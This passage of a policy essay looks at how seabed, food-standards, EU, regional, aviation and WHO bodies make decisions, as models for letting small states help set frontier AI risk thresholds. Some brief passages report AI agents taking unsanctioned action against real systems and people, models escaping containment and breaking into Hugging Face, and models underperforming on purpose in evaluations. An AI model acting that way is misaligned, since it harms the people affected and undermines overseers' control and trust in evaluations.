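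Seeking consensus can also stop a body from acting when it has the votes. The Authority's full Assembly can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote once efforts to reach consensus have failed. In 2025, a review of the whole seabed regime, which the law of the sea convention requires every five years, had broad support. Several members wanted to finish the mining regulations first, and the Assembly postponed the review, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025). A year later, the Assembly could not agree on whether to seek a legal opinion about mining outside the Authority's control. Governments may have good reasons to avoid a vote, because a defeated minority can refuse to cooperate on the next issue, but avoiding votes gives a determined minority more power than the written rule does.

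It also moves the actual decision-making into smaller meetings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Council adopted several decisions in the last hour of its July session that members had discussed only in long closed meetings, which dismayed many delegates. A large delegation can send someone to every such meeting, but a country with one diplomat in Kingston, where the Authority meets, has to choose which ones to attend.

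Even a formal vote depends on attending and paying dues. Only 85 member states, about half the membership, were represented at the Assembly in July 2026. If all 85 had voted, 29 could have blocked a two-thirds decision, far fewer than if every member had voted. The Authority's finance committee also found that 49 members were at least two years behind on their contributions, and it discussed how to apply a rule suspending the voting rights of members in arrears. A treaty that gave each state without frontier AI developers a vote on AI thresholds would need to cover travel and dues for the poorest of them, or its group majorities would gradually come to represent the countries that could afford to attend.

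## Equal votes and unequal expertise: the Codex food safety limits

Travel grants help delegates attend meetings, but not judge the evidence. The Codex Alimentarius Commission has dealt with this problem for more than sixty years. Through Codex, which is run jointly by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization, nearly all the world's governments set food standards together, including numerical limits on pesticides, contaminants and traces of animal drugs. The Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014) gives every member one vote and allows a majority of the votes cast to adopt a standard once efforts to reach consensus have failed. Codex has no separate voting chambers, weighted votes or vetoes, so other members can outvote both the United States and China.

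### Who estimates the risk and who sets the limit

For animal drugs, a committee of independent experts called JECFA estimates how much of a drug a person could eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. It then recommends a maximum concentration for each kind of meat. For zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle put on muscle, the proposed limits were 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of muscle and 3.5 per kilogram of liver, according to Leprêtre (2024), a food-standards specialist. Governments decide whether to adopt such limits. Codex's working principles, published by FAO, call for a "functional separation" between assessing a risk and managing it, to protect the integrity of the science. An AI body could divide its work the same way, with evaluators estimating how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon and governments deciding how much help is acceptable.

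A Codex standard goes through eight steps, with two rounds of comments, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*. Under the Commission's *Amendments to the Procedures for the Elaboration of Codex Standards*, the work should not normally take more than five years. Contested limits can take far longer. Limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, reached the last step in 1995 and were still there twenty years later, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). A five-year procedure that began when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 could run until late 2027.

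Governments have also disagreed over whether the experts should assess a drug at all. In 2012 the European Union and others tried to keep zilpaterol off JECFA's list, arguing that they would block any limit and that the assessment would waste money. The United States replied that nobody should judge a drug before the experts had assessed it, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Codex listed the drug after FAO's lawyer pointed out that it had always listed drugs that met its criteria. An AI body would need a similar rule, because otherwise a state could avoid a vote on a test's result by preventing the test.

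Codex limits are voluntary until a country writes them into its own law, but trade law gives countries a reason to follow them. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement in force since 1995, a national food safety rule based on a Codex standard is presumed lawful, while a country with a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically. Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork* explained that a limit for ractopamine, another growth drug, would therefore make it easier for the United States to challenge countries that banned all traces of it.

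This pressure falls much more on strict countries than on lax ones. If trade law treated an AI threshold like a Codex limit, Barbados might face a trade case for refusing a model that the international threshold allowed, while a state that let its companies ignore the threshold would not. An AI treaty could avoid this by stating that its thresholds are minimum requirements.

### The votes on hormones, ractopamine and zilpaterol

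Codex adopts most standards by consensus. Drugs that make livestock grow faster are the notable exception.

| Year | Drug | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Five growth hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 11 |

In 1995 Spain, speaking for the European Union, asked the Codex Alimentarius Commission to postpone its decision on hormone limits and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed. The Commission's official report lists how each country voted on postponement, and a country's wealth was a poor predictor of its vote. India, Algeria and Kenya sided with the Europeans, while Nigeria, Brazil and Tanzania sided with the Americans. At the same meeting the Europeans asked to postpone the limits for bovine somatotropin and won by 33 to 31. Kenya, Iraq and the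 United Kingdom supported the first postponement but opposed the second, and Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea did the reverse.

The European Community's observer called the secret ballot regrettable and warned that Europe might reconsider its part in Codex. Several European governments immediately disowned the threat. Europe kept its ban on growth hormones, which also covered imported meat. That October, a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits did not bind members (Hansard, 1995). The United States and Canada took the ban to the WTO, whose appeal judges ruled in 1998 that Europe had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. Both countries imposed retaliatory tariffs, but Europe kept the ban and eventually settled the dispute by letting in more hormone-free beef.

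The ractopamine vote was even closer. Ghana called for it, and this time the European Union asked for the secret ballot. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* gives the result as 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and the limit would have failed. About 40 members did not attend the meeting.

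China, India, Russia and many African and Asian countries opposed the limit alongside the European Union, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012). They argued that the science was still uncertain and that farmers should not use drugs to make animals grow faster. In 2009, Europe's food safety agency had challenged the data and methods behind JECFA's estimate. The American delegation thought that JECFA had settled the scientific issues for these limits and that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns.

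Once again, the countries that lost the vote kept their bans. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft response, also asked exporting countries to keep a separate supply of ractopamine-free meat for Europe. It suggested suspending Codex work on any standard that lacked consensus at the last step, and some governments wanted to require a large majority for any vote. The draft also called for sending more European experts to the assessment bodies, answering those bodies' requests for data, and lobbying other countries earlier.

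Europe could ignore the vote because exporters wanted to sell there. Taiwan, a much smaller market that had also banned ractopamine, agreed within weeks of the vote to allow it in beef, after years of American pressure. An AI threshold that depended on trade law would probably have the same uneven effect, because the European Union could insist on a stricter one but Barbados would find it hard to do so.

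### Disputes about facts and disputes about acceptable risk

The difference between these two kinds of dispute is clearest in the zilpaterol vote. Leprêtre reports that in 2023 members agreed almost unanimously that JECFA's assessment was sound, yet 49 voted against the limits. The European Union and China were among the opponents. Most of these governments objected to a way of raising cattle, so better toxicology would not have changed their minds.

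Several developing countries that did not permit zilpaterol also supported a limit because they wanted to check imported meat and protect their consumers. Without Codex, they would have had to develop a limit themselves. A shared AI threshold could be useful to Kenya for the same reason, even if Kenya thought it too loose.

Thailand raised a more technical objection. It accepted the calculations for muscle, liver and kidney, but pointed out that people in some countries eat a lot of other tissues that the experts had not assessed. A toxicologist in Geneva could easily miss this, just as AI evaluators could miss a danger if they tested a model only against software that American hospitals use. Including more countries can therefore improve the evidence as well as the legitimacy of the decision.

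In the ractopamine dispute, the scientific and ethical objections were harder to separate because opponents raised both at once. Trade law gave them a reason to do this, because a government defending a stricter rule at the WTO needs a scientific argument more than an ethical one. Codex has never fully settled how to weigh the two. Its members agreed in 1995 that standards should be based on science while taking other legitimate factors into account, but they were still drafting guidance on how to apply this when they put the work on hold in 2023.

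A hypothetical test shows how an AI body might separate scientific questions from value judgments. Suppose 100 novices try to plan how to produce a dangerous virus using ordinary tools, and six succeed. Another 100 use a new model, and 14 succeed. The difference is eight percentage points, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. A larger test could help answer the scientific question of whether the effect is real, but members would still have to judge whether an eight-point increase is acceptable. Nigeria and Barbados could agree on every number and still vote on opposite sides, because Nigeria might put more value on what the model could do for its economy.

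Some technical choices also require a judgment about acceptable risk. OpenAI's use of 2021 as its baseline for biological threats affects the measured result, but it also implies a view about which dangers people should already have accepted. Evaluators should not make that choice alone, so governments would have to settle the baseline before testing began.

### More countries in the room, but not equal delegations

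Attendance at Codex more than doubled between 1991 and 2023. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991) recorded 77 countries at that year's session, compared with 144 in 2012 and 158 in 2023, when delegates could also attend remotely. The WTO agreement gave governments a stronger reason to attend, and subsidies helped some of them do so.

Delegations still differ greatly in size. In 2012 the United States sent 24 people, including eight advisers from outside government, while the average across all the countries and organisations present was about three. Codex also works through many specialist committees, so a country that sends one official to the main session may have missed the technical arguments that shaped the draft.

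The imbalance is harder to fix among the experts. In 1995 members asked FAO and the World Health Organization to explain more openly how they chose experts and to make sure they chose enough from different regions. But a seat on an expert committee has limited use without data. Much of the evidence on an animal drug comes from the company that makes it, and few poor countries can pay for rival studies. Even the European Union concluded after its defeat in 2012 that it should supply more data. That year it and the United States also warned that the expert committees were short of money.

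In 1995, Codex members first asked for a study of a trust fund for developing countries, and FAO and the World Health Organization launched the fund in 2003. At first, the Codex Trust Fund mostly paid for delegates to attend meetings. Reviews of that phase generally found that it widened attendance more than it improved countries' scientific contributions. Since 2016, the fund has concentrated on multi-year projects that build up food safety work within countries. An AI fund would do well to start with similar long-term domestic projects.

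Expert representation in climate science has become somewhat more balanced. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) selected 721 authors and editors for its sixth assessment, and 44% came from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 37% in the previous round. These countries were still underrepresented, because most of the world's people live in them. The IPCC also reviews published research, which scientists in any country can read, whereas much of the important evidence about a frontier model is held inside the company that built it.

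### Who can test a dangerous model in 2026

Few public bodies outside the United States and China can run serious tests for dangerous capabilities. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, but Britain is an awkward example of a state without frontier AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Several other countries, including Kenya, belong to the network of testing institutes, but membership does not show that an institute can measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that only a limited number of countries were even exploring joint tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

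Besides computers, an institute running such tests needs biologists and security researchers, access to the model without its usual safeguards, and a safe place to run it. Running the model safely is difficult even for experienced teams. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British institute recorded nineteen events in ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A new laboratory with poor containment could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent.

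Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Almost every evaluation body they found lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions placed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. However, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in the sample.

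Many more countries have taken no part in the discussions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a UN finding that 118 of its 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, while only seven had taken part in all of them. The count comes from a 2024 report, so it predates the Global Dialogue and the Shanghai organisation, both of which have brought in more countries. It is also a poor measure of how willing the absent governments were to take part, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the Group of Seven, to which countries such as Kenya do not belong.

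One response is to leave thresholds to the countries that already have expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of standard-setters. It rates a globally inclusive group high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. It suggests that a smaller group of like-minded countries would be suited to setting safety thresholds, because thresholds reflect the values and risk appetite of the countries that set them. But this is also a good reason to include other countries, whose values and risk appetite may differ.

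### Sharing evaluators, advisers and evidence

The most ambitious remedy would be a pooled evaluation centre. Fifteen African or Caribbean governments could share a building, computing power and perhaps thirty staff, which none of them could easily afford alone. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours common evaluation methods and coalitions that pool computing resources and expertise, although it accepts that these cannot overcome American and Chinese dominance. At the Geneva dialogue in July, Costa Rica suggested agreeing on basic technical compatibility by 2027. Chatham House says this could include shared risk categories and methods for testing models in several languages.

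Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would go further and build open testing platforms and shared collections of test questions. This would save money, but the questions for a biological test might themselves be dangerous, and developers could train their models to pass any test they had seen. A pooled centre would need to keep some tests private.

Secondments would be quicker to arrange. A Kenyan evaluator could spend two years at the British institute, learning how to recruit novices for a trial and how to detect when a model is underperforming on purpose. The main risk is that an AI company then hires the evaluator away for several times a government salary. Kenya could require a period of public service afterwards, as some governments do with scholarships, but it would still lose some people, so sending a team would be safer than relying on one person.

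Funded advisers would help countries that cannot build a team. They could brief delegations before votes, as the African support office does for members of the Global Fund's board. AI companies are the obvious source of money for these advisers, but the advisers would need to be independent of them. When Codex considered private funding for its expert committees in 2012, members recognised that the funding would have to comply with rules protecting the experts' independence. A compulsory levy on AI companies, paid into a fund whose managers they did not choose, would be much better than letting a company sponsor the advisers who explain its test results to governments.

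The easiest improvement would be to write evaluation reports more clearly. A report on a model could begin with a two-page summary of the result, the comparison group, the range of uncertainty and any disagreement among the evaluators. It should also state what the evaluators did not test. A minister in Barbados does not need to understand how a model works to ask why a test had only 100 participants, or why all of them spoke English. The summary should not recommend a decision, because that would mix the evaluators' own view of acceptable risk with their findings.

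The main objection to all these remedies is that training changes little without access to the models. A company in California has no general duty to answer an evaluator from Nairobi. A state could spend years training specialists who would still have only public announcements to work from. Developers might also cite the training as proof that they had included other countries.

The objection is weaker when governments are setting thresholds, because a trained adviser can find a weak baseline or a vague definition without access to the model. Evaluators can also practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are usually less capable than the best private models, but the methods for testing them are similar. A country that had trained its evaluators this way could start work as soon as a treaty or a company gave them access to private models. Until then, Barbados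 could cast an informed vote on what "Critical" should mean, but could not independently check whether Astra had reached that level.

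## Delegation with a right to object: the European Union's AI thresholds

A country with few evaluators can delegate decisions to a shared body that has more, while keeping a right to reject those decisions. The European Union's 27 members have done roughly this for AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, who place France's Mistral below the frontier on estimated training compute, none of the members hosts a frontier developer. But together they have authority over a threshold that binds companies in California and Hangzhou. The European Commission, the Union's executive, applies the threshold and can change it, but either the member governments or the elected European Parliament can reject a change.

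### How a model crosses the line

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models for dangers, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold is a tenth of the level that South Korea and China use as a reference point.

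Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so this duty can begin before training ends. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument has to rest on what the model can do. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the class.

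The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria such as its size, benchmark scores and number of users. This lets it catch some dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, and governments elsewhere can use it. Kenya, for example, could base its own purchasing rules on the list, although it would have no say over which models were on it.

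Independent experts can prompt a designation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 of them, with at most three from any country. Every EU member has at least one. Malta, for example, has one and Germany has three. Eleven experts come from outside the EU and its close partners Norway and Iceland, including two Americans, one Chinese expert and one Egyptian. None comes from the Caribbean. All the experts serve as individuals, so the Maltese expert does not represent Malta.

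The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or belongs in the systemic-risk class. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires a majority of the panel's 60 members to support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. If the experts first want documents from the company, a third of them must support the request, and the AI Office has another two weeks to consider it. The AI Office's two reviews alone could take 28 days, one day longer than the time between the first warning about Astra and its release. The panel could have moved faster by relying on OpenAI's public announcement.

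The 10²⁵ compute threshold only determines which models get closer attention. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so it doesn't state how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Companies still define that limit themselves, though the Commission can challenge their definitions. EU members therefore share power over the compute threshold but have much less control over how companies define "Critical".

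### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a global turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion.

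The right to inspect may matter more than the fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets evaluators require access to a model's weights and anything else the company's own employees can use. It also lets them make the company switch off logs that would show what they tested. A company in California could therefore have to give access to its model to an evaluator from Tallinn working for the Commission.

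In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the law. OpenAI released Astra a month after these powers took effect, but releasing a model with Critical capabilities does not break the AI Act if the company has assessed the risks properly and reduced them to an acceptable level. To block the release, the Commission would have needed to find a fault in OpenAI's testing or safeguards.

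So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That autumn, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the scientific panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The companies had to list every such case and explain whether it had affected the EU. Before the Commission's powers took effect, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that Europe had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

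The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is far more than Malta could hire alone, but it is a small team for checking several companies' models for biological, cyber and other dangers.

The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, for instance if the model is essential to a service that the company sells, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But a model that a company uses only for research could fall outside the rules. The models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography were unreleased, so the AI Act might not have given European governments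 any earlier warning.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold, or add benchmarks to supplement it, through a "delegated act", a rule it makes under powers given to it by the legislators. It must first consult experts chosen by each member state. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The European Commission's *Article 97* page states that the change takes effect unless one of them objects. It can take effect sooner if both declare that they won't object.

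Objecting is difficult for the Council because the EU treaties require support from at least 72% of its members, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. That means 20 of the 27 governments, compared with 15 for most laws that the Commission proposes. Eight governments can therefore block a Council objection to the Commission's change by not supporting it.

The population test is harder still for small states. The five largest members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) have about 66% of the Union's roughly 450 million people. If all 22 other governments objected, they would have more than enough states but only about 34% of the population, so they would need at least two of the five largest to join them. Germany, France and Italy, with about 47% of the population, could stop the other 24 governments from blocking a change. They might well vote together, since in late 2023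 they jointly argued against binding rules for the models the Act now covers.

Smaller states have a better chance in the Parliament, where an objection needs 361 of the 720 members. The 22 smaller states elect 353 members, eight short of a majority, because the Parliament gives them more seats per person. But members usually vote by party rather than by country, so those from smaller states may well vote on opposite sides.

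A dispute over energy shows how this works. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to label some nuclear and gas projects as sustainable investments. Austria and Luxembourg strongly opposed the act, but the Council never assembled the 20 governments it needed to object. In the Parliament, 278 members voted to object and 328 voted against objecting, so the act took effect in January 2023. Austria also sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

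As with seabed mining plans, the default favours whoever writes the proposal. If the Commission wanted to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, which would free some smaller developers from the extra duties, all 22 smaller states together could not block the change in the Council. They also could not make the Commission lower the threshold, because the right to object does not include a right to amend or propose.

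The law's first major revision, in July 2026, left the 10²⁵ threshold, the notification duty and the alert procedure unchanged. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed many rules for high-risk uses of AI. A delegated act could change the threshold faster than a new law could, but the objection period alone would usually make it too slow for a decision about one model.

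### What one member state keeps

Malta has about 0.1% of the Union's population. It has one of 27 votes when the Council counts by state, six of the 720 seats in the Parliament, and no veto over a threshold. It also has one representative on the AI Board, where all the member states advise the Commission. The AI Office must inform the Board before using its powers in response to an alert, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, but does not need the Board's approval. Malta therefore has a small vote on the definition but can only advise on a determination.

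The 2026 amendments strengthened that voice slightly. A national authority that suspects a breach by certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own model, can ask the AI Office to investigate. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act, with reasons if it won't. The request has to go through a national contact point, so a government that hasn't appointed one can't use this right. Only eight member states had notified one by March 2026, as 高 reports, though more may have done so since.

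A single member state can also ask the EU's courts to annul a delegated act, without showing that the act harms it in particular. This helps stop the Commission from exceeding its mandate. But judges will not replace the Commission's technical judgment with their own just because a state such as Malta prefers a stricter threshold. The courts can also be slow. When Austria challenged a delegated act, it waited almost three years for a ruling.

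Norway is in a weaker position. It is closely tied to the EU's market and has an expert on the panel, but it has no vote in the Council or the Parliament.

### Does delegation need a large market and a court?

The AI Act binds any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The EU can enforce this mainly because companies want to sell there. If a company refused an inspection, the Commission could fine it or keep its model out of a market of 450 million people, and the EU's courts could decide whether the Commission's decision was lawful. A Caribbean regulator with an identical law would have trouble getting a large company to attend a hearing, because its market is so much smaller.

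Even the EU's influence may be limited. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can keep one model everywhere and prepare more documents for European customers. If developers do this, Barbados would gain little from the EU's rules. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so developers would find it cheaper to follow them worldwide. The second argument seems stronger for measures such as protecting model weights from theft, since a company can hardly secure the same weights only for Europeans. It's weaker for filters on a model's answers, which a company could vary by country. A company could also withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024.

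The courts allow a small state to delegate power without relying entirely on the goodwill of the Commission or larger members. Without the courts, Malta's remaining protection would be its modest share of the votes.

### Delegating to other regional bodies

Other regions have some of what the EU has, but not all of it.

| Body | Members | How members decide | Main difficulty for AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
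| European Union | 27 | Commission acts unless 20 governments or 361 members of Parliament object | Small states rarely have the votes to object |
| African Union | 55 | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails | Little power over foreign companies |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 11 | Consensus | Any member can stop a common position |
| Caribbean Community | 15 | Generally unanimity among leaders | Small market |

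The African Union has already delegated decisions at least as sensitive as AI thresholds. Its Peace and Security Council has 15 member states, elected by region, and under its founding protocol they act on behalf of the whole Union. They have equal votes and no vetoes, and if they cannot reach consensus, ten of them can decide a substantive matter. A similar council could set an African position on a biological capability threshold even if Nigeria and South Africa disagreed. The Peace and Security Council can suspend a government from the Union, but it has no comparable way to punish a company in California. An African AI authority would need its members to agree to bar any company it excluded from all their markets. Otherwise the company could deal with Nigeria separately.

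ASEAN has nearly 700 million people, more than the EU, but its members have been reluctant to create a common authority, and its guide to AI governance is voluntary. Its members also have different partners. Singapore helped found the network of testing institutes, while Vietnam and Brunei signed the Shanghai agreement. ASEAN lets some members go ahead with economic commitments without the others, if all members agree first. Singapore could therefore test models for a few willing neighbours, which would be more realistic than asking all eleven governments to accept its findings.

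The Caribbean Court of Justice can bind members of the Caribbean Community. In 2013, it ordered Barbados to compensate a Jamaican traveller whom Barbadian border officers had wrongly refused entry. But the Community has fewer than 20 million people, more than half of them in Haiti, so its decisions would put little pressure on an AI company.

Its experience of joint negotiation may be more useful. Caribbean governments created a shared team of trade negotiators in 1997, and the team later bargained with the EU over a trade agreement. This gave small islands expertise that few could have afforded alone. When the agreement was ready in 2008, Guyana's president at first refused to sign, arguing that it opened Caribbean markets too far. He gave way within weeks, after most of his neighbours had signed. A Caribbean AI delegate could face the same problem by agreeing to a threshold before seeking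 the governments' support.

### Taking turns on the aviation council

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, has 193 members, which elect a 36-seat council every three years. Some seats go to the states most important to air transport, some to those that provide the most air navigation facilities, and the rest are spread across regions. Smaller countries have formed rotation groups that support one candidate at a time. In the Nordic and Baltic group, Sweden won a seat in 2016 and Finland in 2019, followed in 2022 by Iceland, which has only about 100,000 more people than Barbados.

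Unlike a constituency seat on the Global Fund's board, an ICAO seat formally belongs to one state, and the other countries in the group rely on that state's informal promise to consult them. In a group of eight, a country would also wait 21 years between three-year terms, by which time frontier AI could be unrecognisable. The Nordic and Baltic countries partly solve this with a joint delegation in Montreal, where ICAO is based, so that knowledge is not lost when the seat changes hands.

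ICAO's members have a collective right to object as well. The council can adopt a technical standard with 24 of its 36 votes, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all the members register their disapproval within a period of at least three months. That majority would be 97 governments, and members appear never to have blocked a standard this way. An individual state can also declare that its own rules differ from a standard, which is probably more useful to a government that dislikes the standard.

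### Keeping a delegate answerable

The AI Act's rules for delegated acts are a good starting point for other regions. The legislators gave the Commission power over the threshold for five years from August 2024. The Commission must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before the period ends, and the power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time, but revocation doesn't cancel changes already in force.

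If the Caribbean Community sent one delegate to an AI council, its governments could give the delegate a written mandate to tighten a biological threshold but require new instructions before any vote to loosen it. The delegate would report and explain each vote within two days. Governments would have a month to object to a proposed definition before the delegate voted on it. They could question a vote on an urgent determination only afterwards, and some evidence might be too dangerous to include in the report.

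The rule for recalling the delegate needs the most care. If any one government could recall the delegate, every government would have a veto, and a frontier state could remove an inconvenient delegate by pressuring a single island. If recall required unanimity, the delegate's own government could block it. In the EU, 20 of 27 governments must agree to revoke the Commission's power through the Council, which protects the Commission from sudden pressure but gives a small state like Malta little power to revoke it. For a group of 15 small states, a simple majority of eight would probably be better, with a named deputy ready to take over so that the region keeps its vote during a dispute.

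## Emergency decisions reviewed afterwards: the World Health Organization

A delegate who must vote within days cannot wait for instructions from fifteen capitals. The World Health Organization (WHO) avoids this problem by giving its most urgent decision to one official. Under the International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has joined, the Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". Experts advise the Director-General, the affected government can argue its case, and the resulting recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A similar procedure could help if a model suddenly turned out to be far more dangerous than its developer expected.

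### From first report to declaration

Most of the Director-General's emergency powers come from these regulations (Jansen, 2021). A government must notify WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. A slow assessment therefore delays the notice, so governments should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. WHO can also ask a government about reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers, and the government then has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

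WHO generally does not share a government's notification with other governments until the Director-General declares an emergency or WHO confirms that the disease has spread across borders. This makes it easier for a government to report early, but its neighbours may have to wait to find out.

According to WHO's *Emergencies* page, an emergency must be "serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected", have implications beyond the affected country, and be one that may need immediate international action. A Director-General who thinks an outbreak qualifies consults the affected government. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee. The Director-General picks its members from a roster on which every state can place one expert, and at least one member should be the affected state's nominee. WHO checks for conflicts of interest before each meeting, according to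 PAHO (2023), its regional office for the Americas.

The affected government can address the committee but cannot postpone the meeting, and the Director-General makes the final decision. Other governments have no right to a hearing, even if the disease is likely to reach them next. This would be a serious gap for AI, because the state where a model is built may not be the one most exposed to it. Under the same rules, the United States could address the committee about a model built in California, but Barbados would have no right to do so.

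After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues non-binding "temporary recommendations", such as health checks for departing travellers. The amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) allows the recommendations to be extended by up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, though the emergency itself has no expiry date.

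Since September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert that covers only communicable diseases. The change does not apply to states that rejected it, such as the United States. The disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action across whole governments and societies. The declaration is a stronger warning but gives the Director-General few extra powers under the regulations.

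### Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox

| Outbreak | Committee's advice | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | In favour, 6–7 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 |
| COVID-19 | Split, 22–23 January 2020; in favour, 30 January | 30 January 2020 |
| Mpox | Nine against and six in favour, 21 July 2022 | 23 July 2022 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | In favour, 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 |

Guinea reported the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. By the time WHO declared an emergency in August, nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It found that governments had played down the outbreak because they feared economic damage, and that WHO had been reluctant to challenge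 them. WHO officials had worried in June that a declaration might anger the affected countries, according to internal emails obtained by the Associated Press.

The COVID-19 committee was almost evenly split when it first met, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. By the time the committee met again a week later and he declared one, confirmed cases had grown from about 580 to more than 7,800. An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have made the declaration at the first meeting. The panel also criticised the regulations' rules on confidentiality and verification, and wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval. But it found that many countries did little in February even after the declaration, so the week's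 delay probably mattered less than the month of inaction that followed.

Villarreal (2022) noted that directors-general had always followed their committees' advice. Tedros broke with this practice over mpox in July 2022, when he declared an emergency against the advice of most of his committee. Both sides of the committee had the same data. Some opponents thought the outbreak was not severe enough, or feared that a declaration would stigmatise the gay and bisexual men who made up most of the patients. Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023. It is hard to tell whether the declaration helped, because many of the men most at risk had also changed their behaviour and got vaccinated.

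### The 2026 declaration

WHO declared no new emergency in 2025. On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared one over a rare type of Ebola after consulting the health ministers of the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. According to WHO (2026), it was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee. The regulations allow this when the affected governments agree.

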